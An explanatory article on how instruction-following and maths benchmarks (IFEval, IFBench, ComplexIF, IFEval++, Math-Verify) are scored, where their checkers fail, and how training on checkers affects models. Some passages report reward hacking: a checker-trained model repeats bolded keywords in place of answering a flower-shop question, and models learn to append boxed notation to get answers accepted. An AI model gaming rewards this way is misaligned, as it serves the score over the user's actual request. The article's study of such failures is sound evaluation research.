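Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of the test, reports the average of the four as its final accuracy. For Example A, this is (1/3 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4, or about 0.58. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* also reports this average and calls it the standard protocol.

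The average of the four IFEval accuracies is convenient for ranking models but hard to interpret. A prompt-level strict accuracy of 0.58 means that 58% of replies obeyed every constraint as written, whereas an average of 0.58 is not a share of replies or of constraints. The average also makes published figures easier to confuse, because any of five numbers could be called a model's IFEval score. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 76.9% (prompt-level strict), 83.6% (instruction-level strict), 79.3% (prompt-level loose) and 85.4% (instruction-level loose), which average 81.3%.

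The average also makes statistical uncertainty harder to estimate, because constraints in the same prompt apply to the same response and their results are not independent. In Example A, one opening line broke two constraints. Treating every constraint as a separate observation would probably make the result look more certain than it is. Inspect Evals avoids this by grouping constraints by prompt when it calculates the standard error.

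To do this for the average, it needs a single value for each constraint. Let s(p, i) be the mean of the strict and loose results for constraint i in prompt p, and s(p) the mean of the strict and loose results for the whole prompt. If prompt p has n(p) constraints and the average prompt has m, the value for the constraint is:

½ × [s(p, i) + (m / n(p)) × s(p)]

The factor m / n(p) stops a prompt with many constraints from counting too heavily in the prompt-level part. If Example A were the whole test, m and n(p) would both be 3, and s(p) would be 0.5. The word-count constraint, which passes both strictly and loosely, would get ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. The other two pass only loosely and would get ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 each. The mean of the three scores is again 0.58.

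### Passing with a different edit for each constraint

Google Research's code tests each constraint separately against all eight versions. The prompt passes if every constraint passes on at least one version. The version can differ between constraints, although in Example A a single edit fixed everything.

In a variant of Example A, suppose the model opens with "Sure, here is a short description of a lighthouse:", which has nine words, and then writes only 45 words of description, in lowercase and without commas. The full reply has 54 words, so it meets the length constraint, but it contains a capital letter and a comma. Without the first line, the reply meets the lowercase and no-comma constraints but is five words too short. Loose scoring passes all three constraints because the full reply meets the first and the trimmed reply meets the other two, even though none of the eight versions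 meets all three.

For a prompt with constraints c₁ to cₙ, the code computes the first of these quantities, while the second would require one version to satisfy everything:

- used by the code: loose(r, c₁) × loose(r, c₂) × … × loose(r, cₙ)
- single version: the maximum over t of f(Tₜ(r), c₁) × f(Tₜ(r), c₂) × … × f(Tₜ(r), cₙ)

The second can never be larger than the first. In the altered example, the first is 1 and the second is 0. The four published scores don't show how many prompts pass only under the first rule. Prompts that set a minimum length are obvious candidates, because the introduction that breaks another constraint also adds words toward the minimum.

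### Faulty prompts and checkers in IFEval

A checker gives the same result every time, but that result can be wrong. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, looked for such errors before they built IFEval++, an extended test of whether models cope with small changes to a prompt. They reviewed IFEval by hand, used feedback from other users of the test, and found several kinds of fault:

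| What the prompt requires | What the checker tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The character "#" at least four times | Counts only the letters a to z | The checker can't evaluate the constraint |
| The letter "o" at least six times | Fewer than six times | An obedient reply fails |
| At least five sections | Exactly five sections | A reply with six sections fails |
| Repeat a request that contains a comma, and use no commas | Both constraints | No reply can satisfy both |

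Another prompt specified exactly six asterisks between two tables, but the example showed seven. Three prompts allowed only one language, and at least one of these also included English words in its requirements. That prompt required a joke only in Swahili that included "thursday" and "amalgamation".

The list of affected prompts has 49 entries, about 9% of the test. Of these, 29 share a mild fault. They require uppercase or lowercase but don't say that the reply must be in English. Models usually answer an English prompt in English, so this probably changes few results. The other 20, or 3.7% of the test, are more of a concern. Six contain incompatible constraints, so even a perfect model could not exceed 98.9% in prompt-level strict accuracy. In five more, the wording contradicts the stored values, so a model can lose points by doing what the prompt says.

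A handful of faulty prompts can account for a noticeable part of a model's failures when it has as few as GPT-5, which Dong and colleagues measured at 95.9%. They would hardly have mattered for PaLM 2 S, which failed more than half of the prompts.

Loose scoring can pass a reply to a prompt that is impossible to satisfy. One prompt asks for a story about two people who swap fingerprints, with a title in double angular brackets and no commas. The model must first repeat the request word for word, but the request contains a comma. Suppose the model repeats the request on the first line and writes a titled story without commas below it. The full reply satisfies the requirement to repeat the request, and the version without its first line satisfies the ban on commas, so the reply passes under loose scoring.

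Dong and colleagues made small repairs. They changed the letter checker to accept any character, removed one of the conflicting requirements from the impossible prompts, and reworded other prompts to match what the checkers test. For example, the prompt about the letter "o" now requires the letter to appear fewer than six times. This reverses the original instruction, so results on the old and new versions of that prompt are not comparable.

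Dong and colleagues also developed an automatic check for new prompts. GPT-5-mini receives the prompt, the stored values and the checker's code, and looks for mismatches between them. In a trial with 900 deliberately flawed cases, it caught 898. They designed it to flag anything suspicious, even if that meant rejecting some good prompts. This makes sense when a language model can easily write replacements.

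Checkers that work as intended report other failures. One IFEval prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page "Raymond III, Count of Tripoli" without any commas. A model that copies the page's title into its summary breaks the constraint. The checker correctly reports a violation, but the failure is little evidence of whether the model can generally avoid commas.

### Testing the checkers in ComplexIF

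Xu and colleagues' benchmark, ComplexIF, has safeguards against several of these faults. Its 1,245 tasks with program-checked constraints are conversations with four to ten user messages. Each conversation contains one to three constraints, taken from IFBench and spread over different messages. The tested model receives the whole conversation, including replies that another model wrote earlier, and writes only the final response, which must satisfy every constraint, even one from the first message.

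A language model writes the user's messages and works the constraints into them. A program then compares each message with the original constraint and discards the task if a number or quoted phrase has changed. This guards against mismatches such as "at least six" versus "fewer than six". Next, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to eight final responses. Xu and colleagues keep the task only if at least one passes every checker, which should exclude contradictory tasks.

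They also removed 71 tasks with constraints that don't combine well with a free choice of topic or with other constraints. One type, for lists with sub-bullets, has a checker that rejects any asterisk outside a bullet marker, so a single bold word would make an otherwise correct list fail. Another accepts only a fixed list of 27 European capitals in a fixed order, which leaves no room for an answer to the user's question.

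Despite these safeguards, three of the responses that had originally shown a task to be solvable no longer passed after Xu and colleagues updated their checkers to the latest IFBench code. They kept the three tasks and counted them as failures for every model. Three tasks in 1,245 make almost no difference to the scores, but they show that whether a response passes can depend on the version of the checker.

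A very low pass rate can also make a checker look broken when it isn't. One constraint requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 tested models failed it in all 369 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 4 of the 31 tasks with this constraint and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 2, so the constraint is very hard but possible to satisfy. Leaving out these 31 tasks would raise the models' scores by 0.3 to 1.0 points and would not change their ranking.

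A checker's decision can be debatable even when its code works correctly. In one conversation, the user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence is the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The checker rejected the poem because it treats "Sea-light" as a different word. That reading is defensible, though a human reader might well have accepted the link.

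Overall, ComplexIF is much harder than IFEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and satisfied every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks, while the average over the 14 models was 25.1%. Some of the difficulty comes from the constraints themselves, since models met only 37.5% of them on average. The rest comes from combining them:

| Constraints in the task | Tasks with every constraint satisfied (average) |
|---|---|
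| One | 33.4% |
| Two | 20.5% |
| Three | 12.5% |

Models satisfied about 33% to 40% of individual constraints, however many a task had. An extra constraint doesn't seem to make the others harder, but it gives the model another chance to fail. If failures were independent, a model that satisfies a share q of single constraints would pass a task with k constraints with probability qᵏ. Every model beat this estimate, by an average of 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 points with three. Xu and colleagues think this is because some tasks make every constraint in them hard to satisfy, so failures tend to occur in the same tasks.

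Conversation length had no detectable effect, and models followed constraints from the first message as often as those from later messages. This supports the suspicion, raised by CAPITU's three-turn conversations, that the number of constraints matters more than forgetting. Reasoning also helped more clearly here than in Senthil Kumar's IFEval comparison. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made its responses many times longer.

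All 14 models failed 421 of the 1,168 tasks that Xu and colleagues analysed individually. Most of these tasks are probably hard rather than faulty, because almost every one has had at least one response that passed its checkers. Without such solved examples, it would be difficult to know how many were faulty.

### Constraints that code cannot decide

A program can't judge whether a reply is playful enough or suits its audience, and checking even a simple word limit can be difficult if the limit isn't stored in a form the program can read. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026), which tests how well models follow instructions about videos, combines several methods. Code checks constraints such as valid JSON directly. For constraints such as word counts, a language model extracts the required range from the instruction, and then code counts the words. GPT-5 grades tone, structure and faithfulness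 to the video by answering yes or no.

The hybrid method for word counts sensibly uses a model to find the limit in the instruction and code to apply it. Models are unreliable at counting words in a long text, but finding "between 80 and 100 words" in an instruction is much easier. The main risk is that the model misreads the limit and the code applies the wrong one with no sign of the error. This is the same kind of error as a wrong stored value in IFEval, except that it could vary from one run to the next.

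*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test in 23 languages, also uses rules for constraints that code can check and a model grader for those that depend on meaning.

Some constraints need a grader, as an example from ComplexIF shows. Besides the tasks above, the benchmark has 1,471 tasks with broader instructions, such as keeping to a persona. In one, the model plays Pixel, a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who must admit this when asked about later trends. When the user asked which hashtags were popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its advice as the latest available and did not mention the limit. A keyword search cannot reliably detect this failure, because a model could admit the limit in many ways.

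These tasks contain 10,003 yes-or-no questions. Programs answer 2,044 of them, such as whether the reply contains an emoji, and model graders answer the other 7,959. Xu and colleagues had three models grade the same responses. On average, the 14 tested models were judged to meet every requirement in 68.1% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. These differences come entirely from the questions that need a grader, since the programs give the same answers every time.

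Two graders agreed on 92.7% to 94.5% of these questions, depending on the pair. But every grader answered "yes" about 90% of the time, so two graders would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. The rankings were much more stable, with correlations of at least 0.97 between graders. It is therefore reasonable to compare two models under the same grader, but not to compare one model's score under a strict grader with another's under a lenient one.

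Xu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-OSS 120B favoured its own responses, since it was both a grader and a tested model. It rated itself 2.8 points higher than the other two graders did on average. But it also rated other weak models higher by similar margins, such as Qwen3 32B (3.0 points) and Qwen3.5 4B (3.9 points), and rated strong models lower. This looks more like a general tendency to score towards the middle than a preference for its own responses.

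A grader can also receive a question it cannot answer. Xu and colleagues deleted 462 questions about earlier replies or the whole conversation, because the test scores only the final response.

Grading errors matter most for prompt-level accuracy, because one constraint wrongly marked as failed fails the whole prompt. In VCIFBench, Gemini-3-Pro satisfied 86.6% of the constraints but only 52.9% of the complete instructions. In about three quarters of its failures, it broke just one constraint. Some of these instructions could have passed under a more lenient reading of that constraint.

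Researchers can reduce this risk by checking the reported violations themselves. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (June 2026), Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models produce something with a certain property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked the same models whether their output had that property. A malformed output could have looked like a disagreement about the concept, so they searched for such outputs with an automated verifier and reviewed its results by hand. Malformed outputs were rare and did not explain the main findings.

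Manual review is especially useful when real violations are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 responses break a constraint, and a grader finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About 20 of the roughly 30 violations it reports would be false, even though it graded about 98% of the responses correctly.

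## What a high compliance score shows

If a model scores above 90% on IFEval and every checker worked correctly, the model usually obeys simple instructions about form when they belong to one of 25 types and arrive in a single English message. People often go further and conclude that the model will also obey unfamiliar constraints and do the task well while obeying them.

High scores are now common. GPT-5 reached 95.9% in 2025, and in June 2026 the best open model on the ranking site LLM Stats, Qwen3.5-27B, had 95.0%. But Qwen3.5-27B failed most of the tasks in ComplexIF, a test by Xu and colleagues that uses longer conversations, even with thinking on.

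### New constraints in IFBench

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had become good at IFEval's constraints but not at constraints in general. Some models with only 2 billion parameters already scored above 80% on IFEval. In July 2025 the researchers released IFBench, which has 58 types of constraint that IFEval does not contain, such as requiring two statements for every question in the reply. Some came from users who described what they had asked of chatbots, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying.

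The test has 300 prompts. Each combines one or two constraints with a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The requests came from an unreleased part of the collection, so that models could not have trained on them. People then checked that each constraint suited its request.

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, did better.

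### Overfitting or difficulty

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting, meaning that models have learned to handle the constraints they were trained on but not others. The two tests use the same kind of task and the same scoring, and differ mainly in their constraints. Developers have also openly trained models on IFEval's constraints. The technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes training data that combined synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list.

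The IFBench paper describes a model trained on the same types of constraint as IFEval but with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse on IFEval than one trained on the test's own range. So even within a single type of constraint, some of what a model learns is tied to the values it has seen.

Another experiment compared two training methods on the same prompts and constraints. The resulting models scored 79.7% and 89.7% on IFEval, but the gap almost disappeared on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar constraints, where they scored 29.3% and 30.6%.

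However, the new constraints may just be harder. Pyatkin and colleagues looked for challenging ones, so even a model that had never seen IFEval would probably do worse on IFBench. Novelty alone doesn't seem to make models fail. In CAPITU, the Brazilian Portuguese test, models usually met the constraints on word forms, which IFEval does not cover. They rarely produced an exact number of words, although length is one of the most familiar constraints.

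Training on a constraint also matters less when the constraint is easy. Leaving either all letter-case constraints or simple format constraints out of the training data barely changed the IFEval score, while leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered it the most. The starting model had already had other instruction training, though, which may have included letter-case constraints.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't tell from the gap between the two scores how much each contributes. Measuring that would require new constraints as difficult as the old ones, or a chat model that had trained on neither set. Using base models instead would not be easy, because Pyatkin and colleagues could not run the tests on them before training them to chat.

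A score of 90% on IFEval is a poor guide to how often a model will obey an unusual constraint, whether that constraint is unfamiliar or just hard.

### IFBench scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have since risen a lot. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score, 83.3%, in *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. An earlier Grok model and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%.

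These scores are not directly comparable with strict ones. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs each of 294 IFBench prompts five times and reports prompt-level accuracy under loose scoring. With so few prompts, each score has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the top three are effectively tied.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its index for ranking models overall because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. This is surprising because the IFBench scores that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published in August with its new model Qwen3.8-Max range from 62.2% to 82.8%. The table compares them with scores from the same page on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

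| Model | IFBench | SWE-bench Pro | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.5 | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 64.6 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 79.1 | 60.6 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8 | 67.7 | 43.6 |

The two Claude models are the best at software engineering and the worst on IFBench. Qwen3.7-Max comes last on both other tests but second on IFBench. So IFBench still separates these models, but not by general ability. One plausible reason is that some developers train more on this kind of constraint. Another is that some models tend to produce a readable reply rather than an odd one that obeys every rule. The table comes from the launch of a Qwen model, and whether the IFBench scores are strict or loose is not stated on the page.

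A high IFBench score in 2026 raises the same doubt as a high IFEval score did in 2025, because the 58 constraints and their checkers have been public for more than a year and developers can train on similar ones. Qwen3.8-Max scored 82.8% on IFBench but only 45.5% on ComplexConstraints, a test by the data company Surge AI. Even the best model passed only about half of ComplexConstraints. The two tests differ in too many ways for the gap to prove overfitting, but 82.8% on IFBench clearly doesn't mean that a model has mastered constraints.

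### Ten versions of the same prompt

A model might also pass a prompt in one wording and fail it in another. Dong and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants reword the prompt, three add another constraint that the checkers ignore, and three change the constraint or the task slightly. One original prompt asks for a blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words. Its variants include:

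- a request for "a blog-style article" on the same subject and with the same minimum
- the original request, with an added instruction to separate paragraphs with a single blank line
- a request for around 450 words in place of at least 400

The measure is called reliable@k. For a group of k related prompts, it is 1 if the model passes all k and 0 if it fails any of them:

reliable@k = 1 if pass(y₁) + pass(y₂) + … + pass(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise

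Here pass(yⱼ) is 1 if the reply to prompt j satisfies every constraint under strict scoring. The published score is the average over all 541 groups. With k = 1, only the original prompts count, so the score is ordinary prompt-level strict accuracy. IFEval++ reports reliable@10, so a model gets no credit for a group if it fails any of the ten prompts.

GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on IFEval to 78.4% on this measure, a loss of 17.5 percentage points. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a loss of 35.8 points. Dong and colleagues report these losses relative to the IFEval scores, as drops of 18.3% and 61.8%.

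Falls of this size are less alarming than they look, because any model that sometimes fails will do worse when it has to pass ten times in a row. If GPT-5 had about a 0.96 chance of passing each prompt, and its failures were independent, its chance of passing all ten would be 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.66. Its actual score was well above that. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with each model's exact IFEval accuracy.

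| Model | IFEval accuracy | Relative fall | reliable@10 | Expected with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 18.3% | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 22.9% | 71.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 27.0% | 61.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 54.7% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 61.8% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

All five models scored above this estimate because failures cluster, as they did in ComplexIF. Their reliable@10 scores were still below their IFEval accuracy, which they would have equaled if each model had always passed or failed a whole group together.

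The results for smaller groups give a better idea of how much a change of wording matters. GPT-5 passed the original prompt in 95.9% of cases, and both the original and one reworded version in 93.3%. It therefore failed the reworded version of about 2.7% of the originals it had passed. The figure was 3.0% when the variant had an extra constraint and 2.3% when it had a changed constraint or task. For Qwen3-0.6B, all three figures were between 18% and 21%.

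Some of these failures may have little to do with the wording. A model can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time, because replies normally involve some randomness. Where possible, Dong and colleagues reduced this randomness by having models choose the most likely token at each step. Even with this setting, a trivial change to the prompt can lead to a completely different reply. Isolating the effect of wording would require comparing these failure rates with the rates for repeated attempts at an unchanged prompt.

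A pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B shows how arbitrary the changes can be. It varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" made the model fail many prompts it had passed. Any reply that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the model could evidently have written a suitable reply to those prompts.

Reliable@10 can also change a ranking. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on IFEval++. The model just behind it on IFEval++, at 61.2%, had an IFEval accuracy of 88.4%, four points higher than Gemma's. Reliable@10 is therefore useful for comparing models that look similar on IFEval, though it requires ten times as many replies. It is most relevant to a service that handles many variations of the same request and cannot tolerate failures, while ordinary accuracy is more useful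 to someone who sends a single request.

A service with access to a checker can also avoid many failures by trying again. Dong and colleagues let models write several replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any reply satisfied the constraints. With three attempts, the small Qwen3-4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B with one. The gains levelled off at about twelve attempts.

Training on further variants of IFEval's prompts also helped, raising the reliable@10 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct above 45%, while training on a general set of instructions slightly lowered it. But the training prompts were variants of the same 541 originals, and the researchers removed only those that exactly matched a test prompt, so the improvement could come partly from familiarity with the test.

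### Training with checkers as the reward

Researchers can use checkers to train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, each reply the model generates is given a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. When a program calculates the reward by checking the reply, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Pyatkin and colleagues built each training prompt from an ordinary request and up to six constraints. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the checkers scored each reply. The training algorithm, GRPO, then adjusted the model towards the replies that scored above the average for their prompt.

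The reward for a reply to a prompt with n constraints is:

reward = v₁ × m₁ × w₁ + v₂ × m₂ × w₂ + … + vₙ × mₙ × wₙ

Here vᵢ is the checker's reward for constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ set how much the constraint counts. Suppose vᵢ is 1 for a satisfied constraint and 0 otherwise, and every multiplier and weight is 1. The reply in Example A, which describes a lighthouse after the line "Sure, here it is:", then gets a reward of 1, because only the word count passes. Without that line it would get 3, so training would quickly discourage such introductions. But 60 random lowercase words without commas would also get 3, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the reply describes a lighthouse.

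The method worked well on the constraints themselves. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. These figures are from the paper's results table, which uses Tülu before its last stage of training as the baseline. The introduction uses the finished model instead and reports a rise from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench.

The gain on IFBench is important because the model had not trained on any of its constraints. The largest gain was on constraints about words, where the pass rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Training on checkers can therefore improve compliance with new constraints, at least when the training constraints are varied. However, the same team wrote both the training and test constraints, and designed the training constraints to cover skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying, so the gain might be smaller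 on constraints from an unrelated source.

Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt also gave better results than training with up to three, even though no IFEval prompt has more than three constraints and no IFBench prompt has more than two.

Models trained to reason before answering did better on IFBench. When Pyatkin and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and encouraged it to reason, it scored 54.1%, compared with 44.6% for the Tülu model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B. On IFEval, the reasoning model scored 88.2%, four points lower than the Tülu model. The higher IFBench score fits the view that many of the benchmark's constraints are hard because they require planning, although the two models also differed in their earlier training.

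### Obeying the constraint at the expense of the task

Training on checkers made the Tülu model worse at ordinary requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model grader compares replies with those of a reference model, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores fell much less on tests with definite answers. Accuracy dropped from 84.3% to 83.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 68.7% to 66.4% on MMLU, a knowledge test.

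Pyatkin and colleagues call this over-optimisation, meaning that the model maximises its reward at the expense of what the user wanted. Their example is a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. A usable recipe has to repeat words like "the" and "cream", so a model can't write one without breaking the constraint. Many models write a good recipe anyway, but models trained on checkers tend to follow the constraint instead.

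In a more extreme example from the paper, the prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, four given keywords and at least five uses of the word "interview". The model repeated the five required words in bold, over and over, without mentioning flowers or prices. The printed reply is cut off, but it would satisfy every constraint if it continued like this for long enough.

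To find out how common the problem was, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate replies to the IFEval and IFBench prompts. They removed the constraints from the prompts GPT-4.1 saw, so that it judged only how well each reply did the task. On both tests, GPT-4.1 rated the model's replies lower after the training than before.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model. A summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet would seem bizarre to a grader that isn't given the rule, even if it is the best summary the rule allows. The lower ratings are therefore partly a result of following the constraints. But AlpacaEval adds no such constraints, so this does not explain the fall there.

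One possible remedy is to reward quality as well. Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, and combined its score S with the checkers' reward V:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

The threshold of 7 is roughly the average score that this second model gives. If each satisfied constraint adds 1 to the reward, a good reply that meets two of three constraints now gets 3, while a poor reply that meets all three gets 2.5. Under the original reward, the poor reply would have scored higher. It still scores higher than a good reply that meets only one constraint, which gets 2.

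| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded by checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded by checkers and for quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward avoided most of the fall on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting model as slightly worse at following instructions than the one trained on checkers alone. That description is fair for IFEval, where the combined-reward model kept nearly half of the gain, but it understates the loss on IFBench, where the model kept less than a quarter. The table gives its results after 1,100 training steps, and longer training might have changed the balance.

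## When a formatting error hides a right answer

IFEval and IFBench measure whether a model follows constraints, so they fail a reply that breaks one. In a test of mathematics or general knowledge, however, the scoring program may miss a right answer because of its formatting and mark it wrong. The final score doesn't distinguish this from a real mistake.

### From reply to score

A scoring program for short answers usually works in three steps:

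- **Find.** It searches the reply for the final answer, often with a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text.
- **Normalise.** It converts the answer to a standard form, so that differences in spacing, units or notation disappear.
- **Compare.** It checks whether the result equals the reference answer in the same standard form.

Let F be the rule that finds the answer and N the conversion. For a reply r and a reference answer a:

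score(r) = 1 if F(r) finds an answer and N(F(r)) = N(a), and 0 otherwise

Suppose a reply ends with "the perimeter is 14 + 7√2 inches" and the reference answer is 7√2 + 14. The program has to find where the answer starts, drop the word "inches", and ignore the order of the two terms. If it gets any of these wrong, the reply scores 0.

In Example B, the model ends with `\boxed{71}` instead of the required sentence, "Final answer is 71. I hope it is correct." The score depends entirely on the rule for finding the answer:

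| Rule | What it finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take what follows "Final answer is" | Nothing | 0 |
| Take the contents of the last `\boxed{}` | 71 | 1 |
| Take the last number in the reply | 71 | 1 |
| Ask a model grader whether the final answer is 71 | 71, if it reads the reply properly | 1 |

The answer in Example B is trivial to normalise and compare because it is a whole number, but the answers to many mathematics problems are harder.

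### Hugging Face's re-scoring of 3,751 models

Replies like Example B were common on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its math test, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 problems, all from the highest difficulty level of a larger collection. If the old program found the required sentence, it passed the answer to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and compared the result with the reference.

The leaderboard team noticed the problem when Qwen models scored far below the results their developers had published. In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old program with Math-Verify, its own tool for checking mathematical answers, and re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted. The old program had failed at all three steps. The last column of this table is an assessment of the examples the team published.

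| Answer | Step that failed | Old result | Could the model have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | Find | No answer | Yes, by using the required sentence |
| "So it's 1/9" | Find | No answer | Yes, by using the required sentence |
| The equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, in the required sentence | Normalise | 0 | No |
| The union of intervals (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Normalise | No answer | No |
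| 1/3 against 0.333333 | Compare | Not equal | Only by guessing the form of the reference |
| "k = 1" against 1 | Compare | Not equal | Probably, by writing only the value |
| A matrix against an identical matrix | Compare | Not equal | No |

The replies in the first two rows ignored the format, and it is debatable whether they deserved to fail. Hugging Face had earlier defended its rule by arguing that picking up the format was part of the test. That argument does not apply to the equation or the matrix, where a model that solved the problem and ended with the required sentence still got no credit because the program could not process the right answer.

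With Math-Verify, models solved 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points, but the gain varied widely between models. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in `\boxed{}`. Because the old program had taken more points from some models than from others, the mathematics ranking changed. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top, and models derived from Qwen took nearly all of the places just below them. In the overall ranking, which combines several tests, the top four stayed in place, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

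Hugging Face does not report how much of the gain came from replies that ignored the format and how much from parser faults, but the results by topic give some idea. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), which the team attributes to answers that are often sets or matrices, which the old program handled badly. But some models gained nearly 90 points in these topics. Parser faults can hardly explain gains that large unless almost every answer was a set or a matrix, so the old program had probably failed to find nearly all of these models' answers.

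The announcement describes the listed problems as completely fixed, but it gives no error rate for Math-Verify, and the new program also accepts some formats more readily than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, mostly in scoring used to train models. One of these studies found that models trained with Math-Verify as the checker learned to get their answers accepted by appending `\boxed{}`, the same notation that had earlier lost DeepSeek's models most of their score.

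### Missed answers in 2026

The Qwen3.5-4B model that scored 0 out of 200 for lack of an "ANSWER:" line is a more recent case. A second evaluation gives an estimate of how many of its answers were right. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* reports that a model grader, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 85% of a fresh set of the model's replies. Even if the model correctly solved all 33 tasks that didn't depend on the line, it must have solved at least 137 of the 167 that did. Because the replies were new, this isn't purely a re-scoring, but a different run can't explain a change that large.

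For Claude Haiku 4.5, the grader marked the same replies that the program had scored, which makes the comparison cleaner. Haiku gained 17 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.5 points when the prompt also contained a procedure for solving the task. Even small models trained on replies with the "ANSWER:" line gained 6.5 to 12 points, because they sometimes wrote "Final Answer: X" or put the conclusion in a sentence. One of these models, with 2 billion parameters, had beaten Haiku by 82.5% to 80.0% under the original scoring, mainly because it was better at the format, but Haiku led by 98.5% to 91.5% with the grader.

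Stronger models lose points this way too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which secondary-school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. The prompt allowed answers as a JSON list or one per line without numbering. The scoring program compared answers by position, so a missing or extra line could cause every correct answer after it to be marked wrong.

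They then lightly cleaned up the replies, removing things like item labels and markdown, and scored them again. The scores below combine exact matches with a measure of how many short character sequences an answer shares with the reference.

| Model | Before clean-up | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
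| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.5 | 10.6 |

The clean-up more than doubled Claude's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, from 8.8 to 22.9 points, and moved GLM 5.2 from behind DeepSeek V4 Pro to ahead of it. Sánchez and colleagues had developed the clean-up on problems from an older test, so they did not tailor it to these replies. Members of the olympiad's jury also marked Claude's solutions by hand and gave them 79.5 points out of 100, enough for a gold medal. The jury marked explanations as well as answers, so the scales differ, but its mark is much closer to Claude's score after the clean-up than before it.

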